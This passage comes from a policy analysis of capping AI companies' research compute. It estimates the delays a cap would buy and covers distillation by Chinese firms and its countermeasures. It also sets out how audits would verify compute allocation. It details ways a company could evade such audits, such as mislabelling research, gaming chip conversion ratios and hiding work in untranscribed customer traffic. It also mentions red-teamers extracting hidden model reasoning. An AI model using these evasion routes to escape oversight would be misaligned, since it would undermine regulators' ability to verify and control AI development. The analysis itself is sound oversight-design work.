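The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had little information on how much compute each company devoted to research, so they assumed it was always a third of what the company used for training, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This effectively holds the number of frontier-sized experiments constant, but estimating the second version depends most on data about that number. The first version's estimate is fragile too. It fell from 2.58 to 0.89, or from strong substitutes to mild complements, in a rough correction made after a reader pointed out that better algorithms also make compute effectively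 cheaper.

The two leaned towards the second version but said they had not changed their minds much. Later theory has not settled when a shortage of experimental compute would stop progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models when AI labour can replace human labour but leaves that question to future research.

### What past innovations needed

Another way to estimate the effect of a cut is to ask which past discoveries it would have prevented. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used by the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models. For each one, Barnett used the original paper to estimate the total operations its experiments took and the capacity of the hardware.

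Many of the 36 innovations needed very little compute. The researchers who introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, trained all their models on one machine with eight chips. Nine of the innovations took a negligible number of operations, mostly because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics and could be checked without training a whole model. Some of these still required a lot of hardware for a short time, since testing a method for splitting work across many chips requires many chips.

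Barnett then found that about half of the innovations would have been possible if no project could use more operations than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, its 2019 model, or more hardware than eight H100 chips. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

This seems to point to a low exponent, but the caps in the study differ from the ones companies are now discussing. Barnett limited the size of each project, whereas a cap on a company's research share limits the total compute across projects. A company that limited research to 5% of its 100,000 H100s would still have 5,000 for research, enough for almost any experiment in the catalogue. The company could not run as many experiments at once, and the study does not measure how much that matters. The study also counts all innovations equally, so the half that fit under the cap may have contributed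 much more or much less than half of the progress.

Barnett's estimate has errors in both directions. The papers describe the experiments that worked and leave out the compute researchers spend on failures and on checking that an idea still works in a large model. A method that looks good on eight chips may be useless on 100,000, and a company may not adopt it without testing it at scale. Barnett also had no access to the methods of closed companies, which work at the largest scale. On the other hand, the original researchers had no reason to save compute, and under a cap they would probably have reached the same results with less.

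The compute needed to develop innovations is also rising. Among innovations that took a meaningful number of operations, the number of operations required grew about 2.5-fold a year, and the hardware capacity required grew about 2.1-fold. If those trends continue to 2028, the median innovation will need about 1,000 H100s. A compute cap that would have prevented few innovations in 2020 could therefore prevent many more in 2028.

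### What happens after the cut

Under the power law, a cut in compute permanently changes the speed of progress, but progress may instead drop sharply and then partly recover. A company that gives up nine tenths of its chips keeps the models it has trained and the algorithms it has found. Suppose its capability depends on the total number of operations it has ever spent on training, with each operation weighted by the efficiency of the algorithms at the time. After the cut, this total grows a tenth as fast, so progress immediately falls to a tenth of its old pace. But research slows less than tenfold and the algorithms keep improving, so each remaining chip-hour of training adds more and more to the total. Progress speeds up again until capability grows as fast as the algorithms improve.

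If compute then stays constant, the lasting slowdown in this model is

slowdown = 10^((a + β)/(1 + β))

where a is the exponent for algorithmic progress and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find as algorithms improve. If they don't become harder at all, β is zero and the slowdown is 10^a, or 2.5-fold with a at 0.40. If they become harder very quickly, the slowdown approaches the full tenfold. A company with fewer chips needs better algorithms to reach the same capability, and those are the ones that take longest to find.

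In simulations with a version of the AI Futures Model, the median slowdown was about sixfold, with an 80% interval from 3.5-fold to eightfold. Progress would fall to a tenth of its old speed and then recover to about a sixth. The calculation treats AI development as a single continuous training run, so it probably understates the effect on a company that has to start a new model from scratch.

An evaluator who looked only at the first months after a cut in compute would overestimate its lasting effect. A promise to stop adding chips does nothing on the first day, and its effect grows as the company falls further behind the compute it would otherwise have had, so early measurements would underestimate it. An earlier run of the AI Futures Model forecast that AI would fully automate coding in 2030. Freezing compute at the start of 2027 delayed this to 2039, while freezing it at the start of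 2029 delayed it only to March 2031.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models what happens if compute keeps growing, but more slowly. It measures capability by METR's time horizon, the length of the software tasks that AI agents can complete with a given reliability. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon at 50% reliability doubled about every seven months, and compute also grew exponentially.

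Their model has two parts. The horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Algorithms improve at a rate that depends on experimental compute and declines as ideas get harder to find. When experimental compute grows at a steady rate, algorithmic progress soon settles at a rate proportional to it, and the whole model reduces to

growth rate of time horizon = c × growth rate of research and training compute

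with c constant. If compute grows half as fast, so does the horizon.

The constant holds only if every doubling of training compute multiplies the horizon by the same factor. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, each of which has models of different sizes built with nearly the same methods. On logarithmic scales, the relationship was close to a straight line, with a similar slope for both families. A single shared slope explained 91% of the variation that remained after the researchers allowed for differences between families and benchmarks, and 95% after they corrected for some models' inefficient balance of size and training data. The researchers do not regard the test as decisive, because the line flattened slightly for the largest models and the test covered only two families.

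In OpenAI's own spending forecasts, the growth of compute slows from about 2028. With those forecasts, the model predicts that AI that can do month-long tasks with 50% reliability will arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. With 80% reliability, it arrives seven years later than the trend would suggest. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress they require falls in the period of slower growth.

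The projection assumes that only compute limits algorithmic progress. Under that assumption, more or better researchers, human or artificial, would not speed up progress, so the model excludes runaway progress from software alone. METR's finding that AI labour explains most of Anthropic's recent acceleration makes the assumption less plausible, although that labour also requires compute. If the assumption is wrong, the forecast delays are probably too long.

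In the same model, if compute keeps growing at its old rate after a one-off cut, progress eventually returns to its old rate too, and the company stays a fixed time behind. Suppose a company's research compute triples every year and it cuts the share of its compute used for research from 64% to 15%. It will take about 16 months of growth to get back to the research compute it had, so it ends up about 16 months behind where it would have been, however long the cap lasts.

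A comparison between countries suggests a shorter lag. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an estimate by IFP, an American think tank, that the top American companies have about 16 times the compute of their Chinese rivals, which should give them a lead of about 13 months before counting what the rivals learn from them. At just over three months for each doubling of compute, the cut from 64% to 15% would cause a delay of about seven months. The estimate relies on how capabilities scaled with compute in the past, so if progress is now faster, the same gap in capabilities would amount to fewer months.

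### A year from a 15% cap

Larsen and Dean (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project, estimate in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that capping capabilities R&D at 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion" by about a year. They use the term for the period in which AI improves itself faster and faster. They call the estimate rough and say they published quickly, without much confidence in any one detail. They expect a year to be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the time to set up something more durable.

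The figure depends heavily on how fast AI would progress without the cap. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) reports a median date of July 2027 from the AI Futures Project for AI that outperforms top human experts at nearly everything. ronbodkin changes one assumption, how quickly AI learns to judge whether a better test score reflects a better model, and gets February 2029 instead. That judgment is hard to train because the answers are hard to check.

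A simple calculation with the power law, far cruder than the project's own model, gives an idea of how much this matters. It takes the work that would have remained on 1 January 2027 and stretches it by the slowdown from a cut from 64% to 15%:

| Expected date without a cap | Delay if a = 0.43 | Delay if a = 0.78 |
|---|---|---|
| July 2027 | 5 months | 13 months |
| February 2029 | 22 months | 53 months |

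The early date and the high exponent together come closest to Larsen and Dean's year. If AI is further off, the same cap should cause a longer delay, although the longest delays in the table are doubtful because the lag may level off as compute grows. The number of months a cap delays AI is therefore uncertain by a factor of several, even if the company obeys the cap perfectly.

The group's estimates for other measures are smaller. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining slows progress by two or three days, because research continues in the meantime, but thinks this estimate is slightly too low. If Anthropic had promised to delay dangerous capabilities by six weeks, it would have delivered about 5% to 7% of the promised delay. Amodei's proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay full automation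 of AI research by about two months, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months.

A year of delay is also more useful at some times than at others. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* points out that a cap at a constant percentage produces most of its delay while AI is still relatively weak. The group would rather have the delay later, when mistakes are more dangerous and AI systems are good enough to help with safety research.

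The cap leaves the chips in place, so the company can lift it and speed up again. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* raises this objection to a proposed treaty between the United States and China that would pause software progress while compute kept growing. It uses the AI Futures Project's estimate that ten times the compute makes the intelligence explosion about five times faster. If compute grew a hundredfold before the treaty collapsed, the explosion would be 25 times faster than if nobody had paused. By the same estimate, a company that went from a 15% cap back to 64% would immediately progress 2.8 times faster.

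### Caps with a leak

So far we have assumed that the company keeps exactly to its cap. Suppose instead that some capabilities research goes uncounted, for example because someone classifies it as safety work. Capabilities R&D starts at 64% of compute, as in an illustrative disclosure by Larsen and Dean, and the exponent is 0.43. Uncounted capabilities research uses six percentage points of the company's total compute. This figure comes from the audit error that Dean and Larsen think a strong audit could achieve (*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, full version, 2026).

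The promised gain is the extra time the company would need, under an exact cap, for research that would otherwise take a year.

| Cap on capabilities R&D | Real share with the leak | Promised extra time | Actual extra time | Effective yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 36% | 4.6 months | 3.4 months | 73% |
| 15% | 21% | 10.4 months | 7.4 months | 71% |
| 5% | 11% | 23.9 months | 13.6 months | 57% |

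The table shows that a shallow cut in research compute slows progress only a little. Cutting from 64% to 30% removes more than half of the compute but adds less than five months to a year's work, or about four days per percentage point. Cutting from 30% to 15% adds nearly 12 days per point, and cutting from 15% to 5% adds about 41. The delay per point grows because, in a power law, every halving of compute slows progress by the same factor, here 1.35, but each halving removes fewer points than the last. Starting from 64%, the first halving removes 32 points and the third removes eight.

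Because of this steepness, a leak of the same six percentage points shortens the company's promised delay by five weeks at a 30% cap but by ten months at a 5% cap, where it more than doubles the research compute. With the exponent of 0.78 for automated research, all the delays are longer but the yields are lower, at 70%, 66% and 47%.

The yield peaks at around 73% for caps between 20% and 30%, and is lower for both shallower and deeper caps. At a 50% cap it would be only 53%, because six points are a large part of a 14-point cut. The number of months lost, however, keeps rising as the cap tightens.

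The pattern also depends on the leak being a fixed amount. If the hidden research were always a fifth of the permitted research, the yield would improve as the cap tightened, from 73% at a 30% cap to 84% at 15% and 89% at 5%. The leak is more likely to be fixed if it comes from a limit on what auditors can detect across the whole company, and more likely to be proportional if it comes from mislabelling within research projects. The AI Futures Project assumed a large leak when it modelled a 5% allocation for capabilities R&D in August 2026. It assumed that the safety research done alongside would advance capabilities as much as another 5% of compute, doubling the effective total.

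A regulator who knew the size of the leak could compensate by setting a lower cap. If six points were hidden, a 9% cap would have the effect of a true 15% cap. The regulator could not enforce a true 5% cap this way, because the six hidden points would exceed it even if the company declared no capabilities research.

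## Where the effect of a compute cut leaks away

A company can fully keep its promise to cut compute and still lose much of the effect to displacement. Its research may continue while the training run is paused, or move to machines the promise doesn't cover. A rival may carry on, and may even learn from the company that slowed down. Cheaper computing can also increase total use so much that a fixed share of the total becomes as large as it was before the cut.

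### Software overhang

Delaying a training run does not stop researchers from finding better ways to train. The new methods accumulate, and the company applies them all at once when the run starts. Lifland calls this buildup a "software overhang". He warns that it could cause a burst of progress when training resumes, and that before then, China could steal the unused methods or they could spread in other ways.

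The overhang can grow quickly. The Institute for Progress (IFP) thinks the efficiency of training compute may be rising at least tenfold a year. If it rises exactly tenfold and research continues at full speed, then after a six-month delay the same chips could do as much training as 3.2 times as many chips could before it. After six weeks, the length of Anthropic's delay, the gain would be about 30%. Much of the delay to any given level of capability would then disappear. The safety staff would also face a bigger jump from one model to the next.

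In practice the overhang would be smaller than this, because researchers would have to work without the delayed model and couldn't test their new methods at full scale. A limit on research compute avoids most of the problem because it slows the search for new methods, which is Lifland's main reason for preferring it to a delay in training alone.

### Work on other people's machines

A company under a cap could rent chips its auditors never see, or hand some of the research to a partner. It could also pay to use another company's model to write its code and run its experiments. Lifland mentions this last possibility and the reverse, in which an outsider uses the capped company's own publicly available model to do research and passes the results back.

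Buying research from another company's model is hard for an auditor to detect because neither company has to lie about its compute. The seller truthfully reports customer inference, and the buyer has no extra chips to report. The auditor would have to check what the buyer purchases as well as what it owns, or require the seller to identify customers that are AI developers.

### Cheaper computing and total use

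When a service becomes more efficient, people often use more of it, which economists call the rebound effect. If a company cut the electricity needed for each query by 90% and then answered 15 times as many queries, its total consumption would rise by 50%. A fall in energy per query therefore doesn't mean that total use has fallen.

IFP cites a projection by the Electric Power Research Institute that data centres will use 9% to 17% of American electricity by 2030, up from 4% to 5% in 2024. This does not prove that efficiency caused the growth, since demand for AI might have risen almost as fast with less efficient chips. Measuring the rebound would require knowing how many queries people would have made at the old cost.

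A cap on the share of compute used for research has the same weakness. If a company with 100,000 chips cuts research from 64% of them to 15%, research drops from 64,000 chips to 15,000. But if cheaper queries then bring in enough business for the company to quadruple its fleet, 15% will be 60,000 chips, nearly as many as research had before the cut. A cap on the number of chips would prevent this, although better algorithms would still get more out of each one.

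### The limits on China's chips

The closest thing to an experiment in cutting AI compute is the American attempt to restrict China's, because no government has cut an AI company's compute to test the effect. Since 2019 the American and Dutch governments have blocked sales of the most advanced chipmaking machines to China, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, and in December 2024 the United States also banned sales of the fast memory that AI chips need.

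IFP estimates the United States now has a 50- to 100-fold advantage over China in producing AI computing power, but only about a tenfold advantage in the compute each country can use. It attributes the smaller advantage in usable compute to approved sales of some American chips, smuggling, foreign factories that may make chips for Chinese front companies, and cloud services. The White House says Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, trained its Kimi K3 model on advanced Nvidia chips it rented in Thailand.

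Renting is the largest of these channels, according to 80,000 Hours. The rules stop Nvidia from selling its best chips to Chinese companies but have not stopped those companies from using the same chips abroad. In 2025 four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, because sending the training data over the internet could have taken months. They had rented about 300 servers there and planned to train a model on them and fly home with it.

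Enforcement makes a difference. When Washington threatened to restrict shipments to Malaysia, the country began to require export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%. But in 2026 Chinese firms also bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards that are normally used for gaming and design and fall just under the export limits. Measuring only the fall in server imports would therefore have overestimated the effect of enforcement.

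### How much distillation recovers

Chinese companies also make up for missing chips by distillation, in which a developer prompts one model and trains another on its answers. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, notes that the developer can target particular skills by choosing what to ask. The technique has many legitimate uses, such as making a smaller version of one's own model. Leading companies have come to rely on reinforcement learning, which uses a lot of compute on trial and error. American firms now devote more than half of their compute to such methods, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to the Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. This shift has made distillation more valuable to followers, who can train on the successful answers without using compute on the failed attempts.

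The best-known estimate of how much distillation helps Chinese AI companies comes from IFP, as reported by ChinaTalk. IFP starts from a lead of about 13 months, which is what a 16-fold compute advantage should give the top American companies. That ratio already counts the chips their Chinese rivals rent abroad. IFP estimates that distillation recovers about 6.5 months of the lead. According to 80,000 Hours, this is like giving the Chinese companies four times as many chips. A 16-fold gap is four doublings of compute, so recovering half the lead is equivalent to two doublings.

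The remaining 6.5 months are very close to the measured gap between Chinese and American models. Epoch AI, the research group behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. The Council on Foreign Relations puts the gap at six to eight months. NDTV reported that the UK's AI Security Institute found the leading Chinese open-weight models to be four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten for most of 2025.

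But the close match may be partly luck. In an August 2026 report, IFP put the American compute advantage at about tenfold and the lead at about eight months. It also cited an industry estimate that stopping distillation could add another seven months. If a 16-fold advantage gives a 13-month lead, a tenfold advantage gives about 11 months, and subtracting 6.5 leaves only four or five, well below Epoch AI's average. The ratios may differ because one compares leading companies and the other compares whole countries. The measured gap is also uncertain because it relies on release dates. ChinaTalk adds two months to the American lead because Anthropic and OpenAI often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly.

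The evidence on distillation is also thin. IFP drew on experiments by the Chinese company DeepSeek. In one, according to the Hindustan Times, training a small model on 800,000 examples raised its score on a mathematics test from 14.6% to 45.8%. The examples came from DeepSeek's own most powerful model. The experiment therefore shows that a small model can learn a lot from a large one, but not how much a large Chinese model gains from Claude or ChatGPT.

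NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names six companies and calls distillation the core of their strategy. Some AI researchers disagree. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) accepts that answers from frontier models give a new model a good start in reasoning, but denies that they are the main driver of Chinese progress. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* judges that the campaigns Anthropic first disclosed had a very mixed impact, and Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* also says that distillation does not fully explain the quality of Chinese models. The agencies have better evidence of how much data the companies took than of how much that data improved their models.

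Distillation is only one way followers benefit from a leader. ChinaTalk prefers the word "drafting", from cycling, where a rider saves energy by staying behind another. A company that waits a few months can buy the same training tasks for much less, or copy a method that others have proved to work. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes a small academic team that came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information.

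### The measures against distillation

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI tried to stop this copying. According to ChinaTalk, both companies now hide their models' full reasoning, use classifiers to detect attempts to extract it, and check any reasoning that customers send back to the model. The Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic also charges for requests its model refuses on suspicion of distillation, and that its measures against copying might cost it 5% to 7% of its revenue.

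Anthropic says early evidence suggests that the measures have reduced the data that distillers harvest by 90% to 99%. OpenAI says its red-teamers used to recover hidden reasoning in 54% of attempts and now succeed in less than 1%. Neither figure measures the effect on Chinese models, because OpenAI's comes from a test and Anthropic can count only the harvesting it detects.

A large fall in data may also cause a much smaller fall in what a model learns. Anthropic says that Alibaba exchanged more than 151 million messages with Claude in three months. A 99% cut would leave about 1.5 million, nearly twice the number of examples in DeepSeek's experiment. A message is not the same as a training example, and matching a frontier model takes far more data than improving a small model at mathematics. Still, a distiller who keeps the most useful 1% of the messages loses less than 99% of the benefit.

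Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around the measures. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign proxies, and some sell their customers' conversations as training data. Conversations from legitimate accounts are particularly hard to keep out of the market, as Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) points out. ChinaTalk describes research in which a model learned to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary, and other models improved greatly after training on the reconstructions.

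Programming skill is even harder to protect. When Claude works as a coding agent, it edits files and runs tests on the customer's machine, so the customer sees every action even if the reasoning is hidden. A Chinese company can train on those actions, use tests to check which code works, and do its own reinforcement learning. Programming is also the skill that helps most in building the next model, which is a problem for anyone who wants to slow AI research. In the campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in February, about 13 million of the 16 million exchanges came from MiniMax, which concentrated on coding agents.

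### Whether followers slow down too

Opponents of a slowdown argue that it would hand the lead to China. 80,000 Hours quotes David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, as saying that the United States was only six to nine months ahead and so "every month counts". Amodei supports pacing, but Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes him as saying that if American companies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects that do not slow down will pull ahead.

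Critics of a slowdown fear that Chinese companies would soon catch up with American ones. For that to happen as soon as they fear, Chinese companies must be able to keep up their present speed without better American models to learn from. Many critics point to homegrown strengths such as talent, and more than half of the world's top AI researchers did their first degrees in China. The defenders' case requires that a good part of Chinese progress depend on American companies. The AI Futures Project argues that if American companies slowed down, Chinese ones would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. ChinaTalk similarly argues that if American companies held their models back for an extra six months, their followers would lose about six months of fresh material.

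The useful question is therefore what the gap between Chinese and American models would be if the United States slowed down, as tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*. They separate Chinese capabilities into those that come from domestic compute, talent and data and those that come from the United States. A hypothetical calculation shows how much this division matters. It assumes that Chinese companies' own research continues at its present speed, and that copying can bring them close to the American frontier but not past it.

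| Speed of American progress | Time until China leads, if its seven-month lag is all its own work | Time until China leads, if it would be 13 months behind without American help |
|---|---|---|
| 75% of normal | 28 months | 52 months |
| 50% of normal | 14 months | 26 months |
| Complete stop | 7 months | 13 months |

Even on the critics' premise, the United States would stay ahead for more than a year if it halved the speed of its progress. On the defenders' premise, the lead would last nearly twice as long, but it would still end because followers who lose their source of help still do their own research. A theft of model weights could end the lead immediately. If only one American company slowed to half speed, a domestic rival two months behind would pass it after four months.

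If measures against distillation succeeded, Chinese models would fall further behind, which would give American companies more room to slow down. But Chinese progress would then depend less on American progress, so an American slowdown would no longer slow Chinese developers much. Both sides tend to overlook this tradeoff. Defenders can't count both the full widening of the gap and a Chinese slowdown that follows the American one. In the calculation above, China takes the lead 13 months after a complete stop even if all American help is blocked, though the gap is wider until then.

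Parrack's argument in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026) relies less on copying. He estimates that the United States has nine times China's compute, and argues that American companies could therefore match Chinese research with a fraction of their chips. However, he estimates that a leading American company has only about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, enough for research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. If both devote 64% of their compute to research and the American company cuts this to 15%, it will have about 18% less research compute than its rival. If it started with 16 times its rival's total compute, it would still have nearly four times as much for research after the cut. Whether the United States keeps its lead under the cap could therefore depend on whether its companies can pool their compute and whether China's do.

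The gap should provide more evidence. By November 2026 the United States had tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies, and Zhipu, one of the main Chinese developers, had reportedly postponed releases for lack of chips. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reports that the gap could grow from between three and six months to an estimated nine. If it does, that will support the view that Chinese companies depend heavily on American technology. But the chip rules and the measures against distillation took effect at nearly the same time, so the size of the gap alone won't show how much of that dependence is on chips and how much is on distillation.

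## How a company's compute can be counted and classified

Enforcing a cap on research compute requires working out how much of a company's computing is research. The basic method, compute accounting, was first proposed for cloud providers, which rent out chips and already measure how long each customer uses them. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) introduced the term for estimating a customer's total compute, largely from data that providers keep for billing. A provider could, for example, multiply the time each chip was in use by how busy it was and by its peak capacity. A customer whose total is 10^24 operations can't have used more than that to train a model on those chips, although the total doesn't show what the customer did with them.

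Verifying a promise about how a company divides its compute takes more than an upper limit. The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists both the amount and the allocation of compute among the things outsiders could verify now or soon. Allocation is harder to verify because it depends on what the work was for. In November 2026, Larsen and Dean described how a company could produce a verified compute allocation disclosure (VCAD), the audited report that Lifland had proposed a week earlier.

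### Logging the jobs

The company first creates a database with an entry for every workload, such as a training run or a batch of customer requests. Each entry contains the type of chip, the time window and the number of GPU-hours (a GPU is the kind of chip that does most AI work). The other details depend on the work:

| Type of work | Who ran it | What else the log contains |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Owner of the job | Code and datasets, the jobs and AI agents it started, and the agent that started it |
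| Customer inference | Customer's access key or login | Model, amount of text, whether the text feeds into training, and a transcript if the company keeps one |
| Internal inference | Internal access key | Model, amount of text, any AI research jobs it launched, and a transcript if the company keeps one |
| Monitoring | Owner of the monitor | Model, amount of text, the work it was monitoring, and a transcript if the company keeps the input |

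The links between entries are especially useful now that AI agents start so many experiments themselves. An auditor could trace a coding agent's session to every job it launched, and would have reason to question a "safety testing" label on a session that had launched a dozen training experiments.

The auditor can also compare how much text different jobs processed. In the proposal's hypothetical log, a customer job and a misuse classifier each processed 41 million tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write), as expected if the classifier had read the whole job. A company that invented a customer to hide its own research would also have to invent the matching monitoring.

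But the company still writes the log itself. Larsen and Dean's diagram of the process marks seven kinds of attack, five of them against the logging infrastructure. An auditor therefore also needs evidence from outside the log, such as physical measurements of the chips.

### Converting different chips

Large developers use several kinds of chips, so the company converts its GPU-hours into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and publishes the conversion ratios. No single ratio suits all work, because training depends heavily on how fast a chip does arithmetic, while producing text for customers often depends more on how fast the chip can read its memory. The same chip may be equivalent to two H100s for one job and three for another.

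A company could exploit this by running its research on whichever chips the ratio undervalues. Suppose a company has 85,000 H100s and 6,000 newer chips that officially count as 2.5 H100s each, for a total of 100,000 H100-equivalents. It puts all its capabilities research on the newer chips and truthfully reports that this research uses 15% of its compute. If each newer chip does the work of 3.5 H100s on research, the real share is nearly 20%. An auditor could reduce this error by measuring the ratios on the company's own research jobs and using the highest plausible figure for chips assigned to research.

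### Sorting the work

The company then uses AI and human classifiers to separate capabilities work from everything else. Larsen and Dean count a job as capabilities work if it improves capabilities at all, even if it also improves safety. This includes experiments, training, generating or filtering data, and any internal inference that supports the research.

The company also has to estimate how much of its compute is idle. Some chips are spares, some are down for repair, and some are in new racks that haven't started work. The first column below shows what the result might look like, and the second shows the proposal's example of a company that has moved compute away from capabilities research. Both are hypothetical.

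| Use of compute | Without pacing | With pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities R&D | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% | 11% |
| Other R&D | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The first column adds up to 98%. The missing 2% appears to be customer inference that the company also trains on. Larsen and Dean show this separately and count it towards capabilities, which would explain why they elsewhere give the capabilities total as 66%.

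A rule is also needed to separate research from idle time. Epoch AI notes that research jobs use chips less fully than final training runs, because researchers wait between runs, debug their code and restart failed jobs. If the chips assigned to capabilities research in the first column went unused for a fifth of the time, and the company reclassified that time as idle, the research share would fall from 64% to 51% without any change in the research. A sensible rule would count every hour in which nobody else could use a project's chips as part of that project's use.

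### The fortnightly report

The company publishes the result regularly, for example every two weeks. The report gives the shares, explains the methods and conversion ratios, lists the discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve, and estimates the error rate. It also describes perhaps 30 non-capabilities projects, chosen at random with larger projects more likely to be picked. The sample comes from the non-capabilities work because a company that wanted to keep research out of the capabilities total would put it there.

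An auditor then verifies the report, because readers could hardly do so themselves. In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury examined 61 claims that 12 AI developers had made in public documents and found that only 21% could be directly verified from the information released with them. The percentages in the report would be no easier to check without the logs.

Larsen and Dean want the company to publish the report where a false statement would have serious consequences. They would start with the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires of large AI developers, and later move to financial disclosures or a dedicated law. They admit that executives could still lie, or that employees could conspire without their leaders' knowledge. But a chief executive who is liable for the figures has a reason to find out whether they are true, so the requirement could lead to a good deal of internal checking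 before any audit.

### The balance sheet

One of an auditor's simplest checks is to compare the chip-hours a data centre had available with the chip-hours it reports using. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a version in which the data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, lets others verify it, and then shows that too few chip-hours are left over for a violation.

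Take a hypothetical fleet of 100,000 H100-equivalents. Two weeks have 336 hours, so the fleet has 33.6 million chip-hours available.

| | Chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Available in two weeks | 33.6 million |
| Declared jobs and idle time | 31.0 million |
| Unexplained | 2.6 million |

The gap is 7.7% of the total. If each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, about 40% of an H100's peak, the unexplained hours would be enough for

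2.6 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10^14 = 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP

Three such periods would provide 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. A US export rule from January 2025, cited in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025), used a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The same gap would take about a year to provide that much compute.

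The gap could exist even if the company trained no secret model, because jobs may crash without leaving a complete record or a rack may start work later than planned. The figure of 3.7 × 10^24 is an upper limit that assumes every unexplained hour went into one efficient run. At half that efficiency, the company would need six periods rather than three to pass the EU threshold.

An auditor therefore needs to know how large the gap normally is at an honest company. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, which concerns verification between states, recommends testing the system to find its typical false alarms. The two sides should also agree in advance on a series of increasingly intrusive inquiries that ends with a finding of either technical error or malice. Without this procedure, a company could leave 2.6 million hours unexplained every two weeks and blame its software each time.

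A sheet that balances can still be wrong, most obviously if the company understates its fleet. If it really has 110,000 H100-equivalents, another 3.4 million chip-hours are missing from the sheet, so the auditor needs a count from purchase records, cloud invoices or inspections. The company also estimates its own idle time, so it could close the gap by calling all the unexplained hours idle. If 7% of the fleet is normally idle, that would raise the share to almost 15%, which should attract attention, but the company could hide a smaller amount this way.

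A company may declare its chip-hours correctly but misstate how many operations its chips performed. If it declares that a job ran at 4 × 10^14 operations per second, but the job ran at 6 × 10^14, the job did 1.5 times the declared computation in the same hours. This wouldn't affect a cap measured in chip-hours, but it could hide a breach of a limit on training FLOP. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a verifier could rerun some of the declared work to check it, though this requires a data centre that both sides trust.

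### Research that serves both purposes

The balance sheet can't show whether a job is in the right category. Larsen and Dean's example log includes a research job that runs an evaluation program on a set of reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise. The job could be testing for dangerous behaviour or helping to make the next model better at those tasks. The code might be identical either way, and the researchers might use the results for both purposes.

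Larsen and Dean resolve such cases by counting mixed work as capabilities. They concede they have no precise definition, but say the exact line matters little as long as nobody can get large capability gains from compute classified as something else. Their rule makes cheating harder, but under a cap it also makes safety research compete with ordinary capabilities research for the same chips. A company limited to 15% might drop a safety project as a result. Casper, Bailey and Schreier, who propose seven principles for compute accounting, want standards that leave less room for gaming without discouraging companies from reducing risk, but these aims conflict here.

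Under an earlier proposal by the AI Futures Project, a company would have to spend a minimum share of its compute on safety research and publish the code and results. It could still use that compute for capabilities research, but it would fund the work alone and share the benefit with every competitor. The auditor therefore wouldn't have to judge the purpose of each project, and would mainly have to check that the company published everything it was supposed to.

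The drawback is that a company may not want to use its best code in research it has to publish, and safety experiments on outdated systems are less useful. The AI Futures Project would exempt some material from publication, such as code that reveals a model's architecture, and let researchers ask the auditor for other exemptions. It would start with a minimum of about 5%, which would be tolerable even if all of it effectively went to capabilities research, and raise it to perhaps 25% if the arrangement worked.

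IFP proposes a narrower approach, which would identify the automated AI research activities that pose severe risks and encourage companies to move resources away from them only after they cross a threshold. This would restrict fewer jobs, but the log would have to distinguish particular kinds of automated research rather than just separate capabilities work from everything else.

### Customers as a hiding place

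Some business customers have zero data retention contracts, under which the AI company does not keep their conversations. For this traffic, the log contains only the account, the model and the amount of text. An auditor can see that a customer used the compute but has no transcript to show what it was for.

This problem grows as the company slows down, because moving chips from research to customers, as promised, puts them in a category that is harder to inspect. Suppose a third of customer compute has no transcripts. In the hypothetical allocation, that is about 6% of the company's compute without pacing and 17% with pacing, which is more than a 15% cap would allow for all capabilities research.

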